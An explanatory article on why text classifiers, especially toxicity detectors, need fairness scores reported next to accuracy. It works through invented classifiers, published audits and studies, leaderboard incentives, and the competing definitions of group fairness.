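# Evaluating text classifiers for fairness as well as accuracy

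## What an accuracy score hides about groups

A text classifier is a model that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. Spam filters label email as spam or legitimate, sentiment classifiers label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and toxicity classifiers label online comments as toxic or not toxic, so that a platform can hide the toxic ones or pass them to a moderator. The most familiar measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of texts it labels correctly. Because accuracy is an average over every text in the test, a model can score well and still make most of its mistakes on texts by or about one group, such as women, Muslims or speakers of a particular dialect. Researchers therefore also measure how evenly a classifier's errors are spread across groups, and compare models on both measures.

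### How researchers test a classifier

Most text classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect texts, people label each one by hand, and a learning algorithm fits a model that maps new texts to labels. A more recent method skips this training and prompts a large language model to choose the label. Researchers test either kind of classifier by running it on a test set, a collection of texts it has not seen before, and comparing its output with the labels people gave. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call these human labels gold labels.

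Toxicity is the task that fairness researchers have studied most closely in text classification, and it makes a convenient running example. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, count a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. "Toxic" is then the positive label, in the sense that it is what the classifier looks for. A toxic comment that the classifier flags is a true positive (TP), and a toxic comment that it misses is a false negative (FN). A harmless comment that it flags is a false positive (FP), and a harmless comment that it lets through is a true negative (TN). Five figures follow from these counts:

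- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all texts. The error rate is what remains, (FP + FN) / all texts.
- True positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly toxic comments that the classifier flags. Many papers call it recall.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless comments that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged comments that really are toxic.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all texts, the share of comments that really are toxic. It depends on the test set alone and is the same for every classifier.

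When the category of interest is rare, a classifier can be highly accurate without finding any examples of it. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company that wants to find the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate and finds none of them. Toxicity detection has a milder form of the same problem. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) reports that harmful posts make up no more than about 3% of tweets, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right at least 97% of the time. For this reason, researchers usually report precision and the true positive rate, which expose a classifier that finds nothing but do not reveal uneven treatment of groups, because they too are averages over the whole test set.

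### Texts by a group and texts about it

To look for uneven treatment, researchers need a second label on each text. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) represents each test item as a text, its correct class and its group. A group here is a set of texts whose authors or subjects share an attribute such as gender, race, religion or dialect.

Authors and the people they write about raise different problems, so it matters which of them a test set covers. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) divides gender bias further, into bias in speaking about someone, to someone and as someone. Borkan and colleagues grouped comments by the people they referred to, asking paid raters which genders, religions, ethnicities and so on each comment mentioned. Raters could recognise a phrase like "same-sex marriage" as a reference to gay people, which a search for a list of identity words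 might miss. The labels do not show who wrote each comment.

Test sets that group texts by author need evidence of the author's identity, usually the dialect of the text or the author's own statement. The best-documented case is African American English. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, summarise a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were in that dialect or by self-identified African Americans. The problem also occurs in emotion classification, where *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that two language models missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in texts that used the dialect heavily as in texts that used little of it.

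The two kinds of group overlap, since people write about themselves. Sabadin and colleagues also cite a study of tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. A widely used toxicity service rated many of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because it scored mock rudeness, which is friendly within that community, as hostility.

### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

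An invented test set of 1,000 comments shows how far an average can mislead. Of the 200 comments that mention a certain group, 50 are toxic. Of the other 800, 100 are toxic. The base rate of toxicity is therefore 25% for comments that mention the group and 12.5% for the rest. Two classifiers, A and B, label all the comments.

| Classifier and comments | Toxic, flagged (TP) | Toxic, missed (FN) | Harmless, flagged (FP) | Harmless, let through (TN) | Errors |
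|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, group | 45 | 5 | 15 | 135 | 20 of 200 |
| A, others | 90 | 10 | 70 | 630 | 80 of 800 |
| A, all | 135 | 15 | 85 | 765 | 100 of 1,000 |
| B, group | 44 | 6 | 54 | 96 | 60 of 200 |
| B, others | 88 | 12 | 28 | 672 | 40 of 800 |
| B, all | 132 | 18 | 82 | 768 | 100 of 1,000 |

Each classifier makes 100 mistakes, so each is 90% accurate. The same counts, turned into rates, look like this:

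| Classifier and comments | Accuracy | Error rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, group | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 75% |
| A, others | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 56% |
| A, all | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 61% |
| B, group | 70% | 30% | 88% | 36% | 45% |
| B, others | 95% | 5% | 88% | 4% | 76% |
| B, all | 90% | 10% | 88% | 10% | 62% |

Classifier A is wrong about 10% of comments, whether or not they mention the group. Classifier B is wrong about 30% of the comments that mention the group and 5% of the rest. B's true positive rate is 88% for both sets of comments, so its performance differs only on harmless comments. It flags 36% of the harmless comments that mention the group and 4% of the other harmless ones. Comments that mention the group make up a fifth of the test set but account for 54 of B's 82 false positives.

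None of this is visible in the two rows for all comments. A and B have the same accuracy and nearly the same scores on everything else, so a developer who switched from accuracy to precision and the true positive rate, as the textbooks advise, would still see two almost identical models. Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by their share of the test set. For B that is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95% = 90%, and the small gain on the large set of comments offsets the large loss on the small one.

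The smaller a group is, the less the errors on comments about it affect overall accuracy. Borkan and colleagues labelled about 450,000 comments for the identities they mention, and 2,499 of them mention transgender people. A classifier could mislabel all 2,499 and lose little more than half a percentage point of accuracy on the full set.

Classifier A has an oddity of its own. Its true and false positive rates are the same for both sets of comments, yet its precision is 75% for the group and 56% for the others. The base rate explains this. If b is the base rate, then

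precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With rates of 90% and 10%, a base rate of 25% gives 0.225 / 0.300, or 75%, and a base rate of 12.5% gives 0.1125 / 0.2000, or 56%. Where toxic comments are rarer, a larger share of the flags are false alarms. So whether A counts as even-handed depends on the figure one compares, and the formal definitions of fairness differ on exactly this point.

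Unequal base rates are normal in real data. Of the comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, 8% were toxic overall, but the rate was about 14% among those mentioning women, 21% among those mentioning transgender people and 28% among those mentioning homosexual people.

### The same pattern in real systems

Commercial products can have gaps as wide as B's. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services, using texts from four public datasets. One dataset, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-written statements about minorities. The audit used 400 of its statements about Jewish people, half of them toxic and half harmless. Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of the 400. Since only 200 were toxic, it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of at least 92.5%. Its false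 positive rate on the whole ToxiGen sample was 39%, which is poor but doesn't show how much higher the rate was for statements about Jewish people.

More capable models have narrowed such gaps but not closed them. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on HateCheck, a suite of short hateful and harmless statements. It scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless texts that the model lets through. All four scored above 0.95, but two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about six other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. These errors are false negatives, the reverse of classifier B's, so they let abuse of women through.

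A gap between groups can come from the test set as well as from the classifier. One of Wang and Song's models wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false positives on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of the group use among themselves, and the test set, HateCheck, includes such items for only some groups. On sentences that were identical for all seven groups, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points. The model's trouble with reclaimed slurs is a real fault, but the raw figures suggest a general tendency to flag any mention of Black people.

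The gold labels may also be unreliable, because they record people's judgments of a text. In the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, annotators who were told the likely dialect of a tweet became significantly less likely to call it offensive. If annotators over-label one dialect as offensive, a classifier that reproduces their labels will score well on accuracy, and its false positives on that dialect will be counted as correct. Error rates by group will miss these mistakes too, because they are calculated from the same labels.

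### Bias inside the model and errors on the task

Besides counting errors by group, evaluators can look for bias in how a model represents words. Language-processing systems turn each word into a list of numbers, called a word embedding, which they learn from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so embeddings can reflect stereotypes in the text. For example, male words may lie closer to words about careers, and female words closer to words about family.

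The most common measure of this is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For a single word w and two lists of words, A (say, career) and B (family), it computes

s(w, A, B) = mean similarity of w to the words in A − mean similarity of w to the words in B,

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. WEAT adds up s over a list of male words, subtracts the sum over a list of female words, and divides by the standard deviation to put the result on a common scale. Zero means that the two lists lean equally towards career and family. Researchers call bias of this kind intrinsic, and call unequal errors on a task, such as classifier B's, extrinsic.

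Much early work tried to reduce intrinsic bias in the hope that extrinsic bias would fall with it. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested whether it does in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They trained word embeddings with two standard algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and made them more or less biased by either rebalancing the training text or adjusting the embeddings afterwards. They built a new system on each version and measured its errors. The tasks were hate speech detection in English and Spanish, and English coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. Over hundreds of models, they found no correlation that held across tasks and languages between WEAT and the gaps in precision or true positive rate.

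For coreference with word2vec, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the performance gap between groups. For English hate speech detection, there was no overall correlation. The gap in true positive rate tended to rise with WEAT when the researchers had altered the embeddings, but to fall as WEAT rose when they had rebalanced the text. Results also differed between the unaltered embeddings. Precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

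Later studies have qualified this result, though less for text classification than for other tasks. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) re-analysed the relationship using WEAT word lists drawn from the task data, so that both measures concerned the same bias. Correlations with coreference errors became moderate to high, but those with hate speech detection stayed weak or absent. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger correlations in large language models, of at least 0.94 between gender bias before and after prompting on a coreference task. However, it measures intrinsic bias by the model's choice of words on the same test sentences, which is closer to measuring behaviour a second time than to measuring embeddings. The choice of test data can matter a great deal. *Choose Your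 Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment that had found a strong correlation, but measured intrinsic bias on a different dataset from the task, and the correlation disappeared.

Checking a text classifier for fairness therefore requires counting its mistakes on each group, even if its embeddings score well on a bias test. The 2024 re-analysis found a gap between groups of sentences even for coreference, where the two kinds of bias do rise and fall together. When the WEAT score was exactly zero, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, still differed by about 0.1 between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that went against them.

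## The argument for scoring fairness next to accuracy

One can agree that someone should count a classifier's errors by group and still leave the job to outside auditors or to a separate paper. The case for printing a fairness score in the same table as accuracy, for the same model, rests on four claims:

1. Rankings influence which models researchers build.
2. The people who use a classifier, and the people whose texts it labels, have an interest in how its errors fall across groups.
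3. A model's accuracy does not settle how evenly its errors fall.
4. Researchers should measure fairness on the same task and model as accuracy, and not leave it to a specialist test.

The evidence is strongest for the claim about accuracy and thinnest for the claim about rankings.

### Rankings and what researchers build

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their score on a shared test. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, used microeconomics to argue that leaderboards in natural language processing (NLP) are a poor guide to what people need from a model. In economics, the utility of a good is the benefit that a consumer gets from it. A practitioner, meaning someone who puts a model to work, gets utility from several properties at once, including accuracy, speed, small size and fairness. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat the leaderboard as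 a second consumer, whose utility depends only on a model's rank. They admit that this is an unorthodox way to describe a table, but it gives them two functions to compare:

practitioner's utility = f(accuracy, speed, compactness, fairness, …)

leaderboard's utility = g(rank), where rank depends on accuracy alone.

The assumptions about f and g are weak: improving one property while the others stay fixed never lowers f, and moving up the ranking never lowers g. Any gain in accuracy can raise f, but it raises g only if the model overtakes another model, so g rises in steps. A change in fairness does not affect g. The invented classifiers A and B from the previous section would tie on such a leaderboard, although B's errors fall far more heavily on one group.

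If researchers build for the leaderboard, they will neglect whatever the ranking leaves out. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which a simple model based on short runs of words scores 78%, an older neural network 81% and the best model 92%. A lightweight model at 85% would suit many users, but it would not top the ranking, so few researchers would build one. They cite a real case, the leaderboard for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs on which models must judge whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Most of its entries are large models that score above 85%. This is weak evidence, since large models may dominate because they work better.

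They also concede that people build efficient models without any reward from a leaderboard. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster, and keeps 97% of BERT's language understanding. This concession weakens the argument about efficiency more than the argument about fairness. A company that runs a model pays for the computing, so it has its own reason to want a cheaper one, but uneven errors mostly harm the people the model gets wrong.

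Direct evidence on how researchers use leaderboards is recent and small. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students. Seven chose language models mainly on the recommendation of colleagues and other people they trusted, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards for such models. The researchers in NLP, the field that builds and publishes these models, felt pressure to compare their work with the state of the art, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported none. Rankings may therefore have little influence on researchers choosing a tool but a good deal on those trying to publish a new model.

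Companies care about rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by the votes of people who compare their answers, had an undisclosed policy that let a small group of companies test many variants of a model in private and release only the one that scored best. A ranking can therefore direct companies' effort, though some of the effort in this case went into selecting a lucky or well-adapted variant. If a leaderboard added a fairness column, companies would try to raise their fairness scores in the same ways.

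Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require developers to report more figures, so that each user can re-rank the models. They do not propose a better universal ranking, because practitioners want different things. One figure they suggest is performance on the worst-off group, following the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the least advantaged people.

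### Who bears the errors

The two kinds of error in toxicity detection hurt different people. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) points out that people targeted by a toxic comment may feel threatened or disrespected when a classifier misses it. When a classifier flags a harmless comment, the writer may see this as censorship, which is especially troubling if it removes members of a minority from the conversation. An overall error rate combines both kinds of error and averages them over everyone, so it does not show who was harmed.

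Other classifiers affect people's livelihoods. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, studied language models that grade call-centre workers from transcripts of their calls, and these grades feed into pay and promotion. Employers have a legal as well as a moral reason to check the grades for fairness, because European data protection law and American employment guidelines restrict automated decisions that materially affect workers.

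Still, the utility model counts only the people who choose a classifier, and they are seldom the people it labels. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume that practitioners value fairness, but interviews suggest that companies value it unevenly. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed ten representatives of organisations that develop AI models. One, from a for-profit developer, said that evaluations often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator, and called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies concentrate on toxic output because it threatens their reputation more than bias and unequal performance do.

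Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that researchers could infer what users want from the models they choose, a method economists call revealed preference. Using this method to set the weight of a fairness score would capture the preferences of buyers but not those of the people whose comments they moderate. The claim that people have an interest in how errors are distributed is therefore sound as a moral claim about the people being moderated, but much less reliable as a prediction of what buyers will demand.

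A common objection is that no general benchmark can measure fairness, because fairness depends on the use. One developer whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed called bias "very contextual". The objection has some merit, since no benchmark can certify a classifier for every platform. Uneven false positives silence people on a platform that deletes flagged comments automatically, but if a human moderator reviews those comments, a false positive causes some delay, and missed abuse may be the greater worry. Local norms differ too, as the drag queens' mock insults showed.

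Reuel and colleagues accept that bias depends on context, but still list it among the things developers should report because a model's general tendencies are useful to know. Dependence on context is a weaker objection to scoring fairness in text classifiers than in general-purpose models, since a toxicity benchmark already fixes the task and the labels. The objection also applies to accuracy, because a classifier that does well on comments under news articles may do badly on gaming chat, yet nobody concludes that benchmarks should stop reporting accuracy. The objection does support publishing the true and false positive rates for each group separately, so that a platform can weigh them according to what it does with flagged text.

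### How far accuracy limits unfairness

If accurate models were always fair, a second score would be redundant. Arithmetic gives this idea some support. Let e be a classifier's overall error rate, w the share of the test set that belongs to a group, and e_g the error rate on that group. The group's errors are part of the total, so e is at least w × e_g, and therefore

e_g ≤ e / w.

If a group makes up 20% of the texts, a classifier with an overall error rate of 10% can have an error rate of up to 50% on that group, while one with an overall rate of 1% can have at most 5%. Higher accuracy therefore leaves less room for a large gap. But overall accuracy barely limits the error rate on very small groups, as the example of comments about transgender people showed. Within these limits, experiments are needed to find out whether accurate models are also fair.

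Baldini and colleagues ran the most direct study of fairness and accuracy in text classification. They took 14 language models already trained on large collections of text and fine-tuned each one, which means training it further on labelled examples, to detect toxicity. The models had between 12 million and 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The texts were comments on news articles, from the Jigsaw dataset, and posts from Twitter and the similar site Gab, from the HateXplain dataset. The researchers compared texts that mention religion with texts that do not, and did the same for race and gender. Their fairness score was the larger of two gaps between the groups, the difference in true positive rate and the difference in false positive rate. A score of zero means that each rate is the same for both groups, a condition called equalized odds. They measured accuracy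 mainly with balanced accuracy, because toxic comments are rare in Jigsaw.

The models differed more in fairness than in balanced accuracy. The least fair model's fairness gap was 0.10 larger than the fairest model's on Jigsaw and 0.15 larger on HateXplain. Larger models tended to have smaller gaps, but the correlations were only −0.36 on Jigsaw and −0.19 on HateXplain, so size accounts for roughly 13% and 4% of the variation. The small model DistilBERT had the best combination of accuracy and fairness for HateXplain texts about religion.

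Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines the examples used in each training step and the starting values of the final layers. Across seeds, the balanced accuracy of DeBERTa-large, the biggest model in the study, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while its fairness gap for religion on HateXplain ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A developer who picked among these versions by accuracy would be picking their fairness more or less at random. The effect was smaller on Jigsaw, at most about 0.05.

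On Jigsaw, the gap generally kept shrinking with more training data, even after accuracy had levelled off, so a developer who watched only accuracy would stop collecting examples too soon. On HateXplain, which is much smaller, accuracy was still rising and the gap moved up and down without a trend.

Some of this variation is noise, and a fairness gap is noisier than accuracy by construction, because it compares rates over small parts of the test set. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n texts is about

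1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

In the invented test set of the previous section, classifier A's accuracy of 90% is based on 1,000 comments and has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Its true positive rate for the group is also 90%, but is based on only 50 toxic comments and has a margin of error of about 8 points. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) criticises theoretical work on fairness metrics for concentrating on large datasets, when many companies work with small or medium-sized ones. With these smaller datasets, a developer could easily mistake a chance result for evidence of fairness. The solution is to test on larger samples of each group, not to report accuracy alone. Until test sets include such samples, evaluations should report the margin of error next to the fairness score.

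Coarse groups are another limitation. Baldini and colleagues mostly put all comments that mention religion in one group. When they split this group up for one model, BERT on Jigsaw, the gap was 0.18 for religion as a whole, 0.20 for comments that mention Muslims and 0.06 for comments that mention Jews.

### Eighteen models grading the same calls

All the models in that experiment are small by present standards. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 18 newer models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, on 3,000 real call-centre transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer, and human labels served as the correct answers. The researchers then altered details that should make no difference and checked whether the model's answer changed. Some of the 13 kinds of alteration changed the agent's identity, for example by using a name and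 pronouns that suggested another gender. Others changed the context, such as the agent's past scores, or the style, such as the degree of politeness.

The table gives accuracy on the original transcripts and the flip rate averaged over all 13 kinds of alteration. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the verdict changed.

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 93.84% | 6.93% |
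| Claude 4 Sonnet | 93.15% | 5.41% |
| GPT-4o | 83.22% | 8.45% |
| GPT-5 mini (low setting) | 81.16% | 6.28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.45% | 10.91% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.45% | 10.57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.94% | 12.95% |

The two most accurate models flipped relatively rarely and the least accurate flipped most, but accuracy and consistency were only loosely related among the models in between. GPT-5 mini was less than two points more accurate than GPT-4o mini but flipped little more than half as often. GPT-4o was more accurate than GPT-5 mini but flipped more often. An employer choosing among models that are about 80% accurate would learn little from their accuracy about which one grades most consistently.

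The pattern at the top has a mathematical reason. The correct answer stays the same when only the agent's name changes, so if a verdict flips, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. The flip rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of the error rates on the two versions. If a model is equally accurate on both, this maximum is twice its error rate, or about 12% for Nova Premier and 41% for GPT-4o mini. The maximum is lower for more accurate models, which may be one reason accuracy and fairness rose together across the models in HELM, a broad benchmark of language models.

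Most of the 13 alterations have nothing to do with identity, so these flip rates are not pure measures of discrimination. Showing the model earlier coaching notes about the agent had the largest effect, flipping 16.4% of verdicts on average. Changing only a name to suggest another ethnicity flipped 6.0%, and changing it to suggest another religion flipped 6.3%. Adding phrases such as "Inshallah" or a few words of Spanish raised the rates to 9.7% for ethnicity and 9.2% for religion.

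A model's verdict can also change when the same request is repeated. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that this happened 1.3% of the time for Claude 4 Sonnet, well below its flip rate of 5.4%. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 9.0% and 10.9%, so most of its apparent unfairness could be instability. The flip rate also doesn't show which agent was treated worse. A model that marked down women in half of the flipped cases and men in the other half could have the same flip rate as one that marked down women in all of them.

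The study supports a modest version of the claim. Accuracy gives some indication of how evenly a model treats people, more at the top of the range than in the middle, but not enough to replace a separate measurement of fairness.

### The same task and the same model

A fairness score can mislead as badly as an accuracy score when it is reported alone. A toxicity classifier that never flags anything has true and false positive rates of zero for every group, so it satisfies equalized odds perfectly, and changing a name in the text never changes its output. Only an accuracy score, preferably balanced accuracy, shows that it is useless. Both scores must come from the same predictions, or a developer can report the accuracy of one version of a model and the fairness of another.

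Specialist bias tests are no substitute for scoring a classifier's fairness next to its accuracy. StereoSet's leaderboard ranks language models by how unbiased they are, but the ranking does not show how a toxicity classifier built on one of them will treat comments about Muslims. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that bias in a model's word representations is a poor predictor of its errors on a task. Baldini and colleagues conclude that dataset creators should label the groups in their texts so that others can measure fairness as close as possible to the point of use.

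Researchers have tended to study one aspect of a system at a time. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022), in *Square One Bias in NLP*, read the 461 papers presented as talks at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one of the field's main conferences. They recorded whether each paper contributed to any of four topics besides performance: fairness and bias, efficiency, interpretability, and languages other than English. Only 6.3% evaluated bias or fairness, while 38.8% used no measure except accuracy or the related F1 score. 6.1% contributed to more than one of the four topics. All six papers in the ethics track dealt with fairness, and none addressed a second topic.

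The count is limited evidence for scoring fairness next to accuracy. Ruder and colleagues did not include accuracy among the four topics, so a paper that reported both accuracy and fairness would fall under only one topic. At most 6.3% of the papers therefore reported the two together. The count is also five years old, and the field has since reorganised around large language models.

The closest recent equivalent covers developers' reports instead of research papers. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers had published with new models, and scored how much detail each gave on seven social issues. A report scored 0 if it said nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them. Weighted by the number of models, their quarterly averages for bias come to 0.87 in 2023, 0.58 in 2024 and 0.57 in the first three quarters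 of 2025. For unequal performance across groups, the issue closest to the error gaps discussed here, the averages are 0.61, 0.74 and 0.68. Both issues thus averaged less than the score for a vague mention, and only bias scored lower in 2025 than in 2023. Meta, for example, gave detailed bias results for its early Llama models but only vague remarks for the latest release in the study.

Outside researchers have partly made up for this. The third-party evaluations that Reuel and colleagues gathered scored 2.64 on average, against 0.77 for developers' own reports. The comparison favors outside researchers, because the search looked for third-party evaluations of these issues but included every developer's report, whether or not it discussed them. Outside researchers also concentrate on popular models. Still, some of the best fairness testing comes from specialists, and the case for a joint score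 holds whoever does the measuring, as long as they test the same model on the same task and publish both the accuracy and fairness results.

### False assurance and flattering metrics

A published fairness score may persuade people that a model is fair when it has only passed a narrow test. *Dynaboard* (2021) describes a platform that runs submitted models on its own servers and ranks them by the Dynascore, an adjustable combination of several measures. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, who built the platform, feared that a fairness metric might encourage spurious claims, give people "a false sense of fairness" and tempt developers to tune their models to the metric. They included one anyway because they thought an imperfect metric was better than none, and they planned to re-test old models whenever a better metric appeared.

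An imperfect fairness metric can give false assurance. Dynaboard's test swaps gendered words and names and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The call-centre study later found that changing names alone flipped about 6% of verdicts, while changing names and adding cultural phrases flipped more than 9%, so a test that only swaps names can miss a good part of the problem. Whether an imperfect metric is better than none depends on how people read it. Readers are likely to trust a column headed "fairness" more than one headed "predictions unchanged after name swaps". But leaving the column out can also mislead them, since they may take a high accuracy score to mean that a model works well for everybody.

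Extra metrics also give developers more chances to find one that makes their model look good. Suppose that ten equally good models compete on five unrelated metrics. Each model has a 10% chance of ranking first on any one metric by luck, and a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of ranking first on at least one of the five. Dynaboard partly addresses this problem by running the same copy of a model on every test set, so developers can't report only the good results.

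Developers can still choose which trained copy of a model to submit. Companies exploited this choice on Chatbot Arena, which had a single ranking, by testing private variants. The DeBERTa-large results show how much it could improve a fairness score. A developer could train several versions and submit the one with a gap of 0.11, while the next user to train the model might get 0.30. Even without such selection, the top model on a leaderboard probably owes part of its lead to luck in the choice of test items, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found for current language models. It estimates that halving the exaggeration in the winner's score takes about four times as many test items. The exaggeration is likely to be worse for fairness scores, which rest on smaller samples. Benchmarks can limit it by asking for the average and spread over several training runs. Baldini and colleagues reported both,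 using eleven runs for each point, when they varied the amount of training data.

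## Measures of group fairness for text classifiers

Classifier A makes errors at the same rates on both sets of comments, but its flags are more often correct for one set than for the other. Whether it counts as fair depends on the definition of fairness, and the literature offers many. Czarnowska (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, surveyed 146 papers on social bias and reduced their fairness metrics to three general forms. When metrics disagreed about a model, it was usually because they used different parameters within these forms. The most basic choice is which statistic should be equal across groups.

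### Four definitions

In the toxicity example, write P(flagged | toxic, group) for the share of toxic comments mentioning the group that the classifier flags, and likewise for other combinations. The four most common definitions are then:

- Demographic parity: P(flagged | group) = P(flagged | others).
- Equal opportunity: P(flagged | toxic, group) = P(flagged | toxic, others). The true positive rates are equal.
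- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and so does P(flagged | harmless, group) = P(flagged | harmless, others). The true positive rates are equal, and so are the false positive rates.
- Equal precision: P(toxic | flagged, group) = P(toxic | flagged, others).

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls demographic parity "statistical parity", equal precision "predictive parity", and equal false positive and false negative rates "error rate balance".

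Demographic parity depends only on which comments a classifier flags, not on whether it flags them correctly. On a platform that deletes flagged comments, it measures whether the platform deletes a larger share of comments about one group, for whatever reason. It needs no gold labels, so annotators' prejudices cannot distort it. However, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) considers it seriously flawed. A classifier could pass by flagging the toxic comments in one group and an equal share of comments at random in the other. If base rates of toxicity differ between groups, a classifier that makes no mistakes fails, because it flags each group's comments at that group's base rate.

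Hardt and colleagues instead proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity, both of which a perfect classifier satisfies. They had in mind decisions such as lending, where people want the positive label. Equal opportunity then means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. In toxicity detection, the positive label counts against the writer, and equal true positive rates protect the people whom toxic comments target, because the classifier catches the same share of abuse against each group. Equal false positive rates protect writers, but of the two measures, only equalized odds requires them.

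Equal precision matters to whoever acts on the flags. If 75% of flags are correct on comments about one group and 45% on comments about another, a moderator who trusts all flags equally will wrongly remove a larger share of the flagged comments about the second group. A moderator who notices the difference may start to ignore flags on those comments, including the correct ones.

### Scoring classifiers A and B

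The counts for A and B give the following results. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Statistic | A, group | A, others | A, gap | B, group | B, others | B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 30% | 20% | 10 | 49% | 14.5% | 34.5 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | 0 | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 0 | 36% | 4% | 32 |
| Precision | 75% | 56% | 19 | 45% | 76% | 31 |

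B passes equal opportunity exactly, so it would appear perfectly fair in a paper that reported only this measure. It fails the other three by more than 30 points. A passes equal opportunity and equalized odds but fails demographic parity and equal precision.

A's failure on demographic parity is only weak evidence against it, because a perfect classifier would fail by more. A perfect classifier would flag 25% of the comments that mention the group and 12.5% of the others, a gap of 12.5 points, compared with 10 for A. Hardt and colleagues also describe a looser version of demographic parity, based on the "80% rule" in the legal literature, under which one group's rate of favourable outcomes must be at least 80% of the other's. If the favourable outcome is having a comment let through, A passes with rates of 70% and 80%, a ratio of 0.88, while B fails with rates of 51% and 85.5%, a ratio of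 0.60.

A's gap in precision is harder to dismiss, since 19 points is a large difference in how far a moderator can rely on a flag. But A's flags are more reliable for comments that mention the group than for other comments, whereas B's are less reliable.

### Why A cannot pass every test

By the formula for precision, A's flags are less reliable for the other comments because toxic comments are rarer among them. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) shows that many pairs of fairness criteria can hold together only if the classifier makes no errors or if one group's four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) are all the same multiple of the other group's.

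Chouldechova expressed the conflict as an equation, which rearranges the formula for precision. Write p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for precision (from "positive predictive value"). Then, in any group,

(1 − PPV) / PPV = false positives / true positives = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p].

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

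The equation matches the table for both sets of A's comments. For those that mention the group, p is 0.25 and PPV is 0.75, which gives 1/3 × 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.10. For the others, p is 0.125 and PPV is 0.5625, which gives 1/7 × 7/9 × 0.9 = 0.10.

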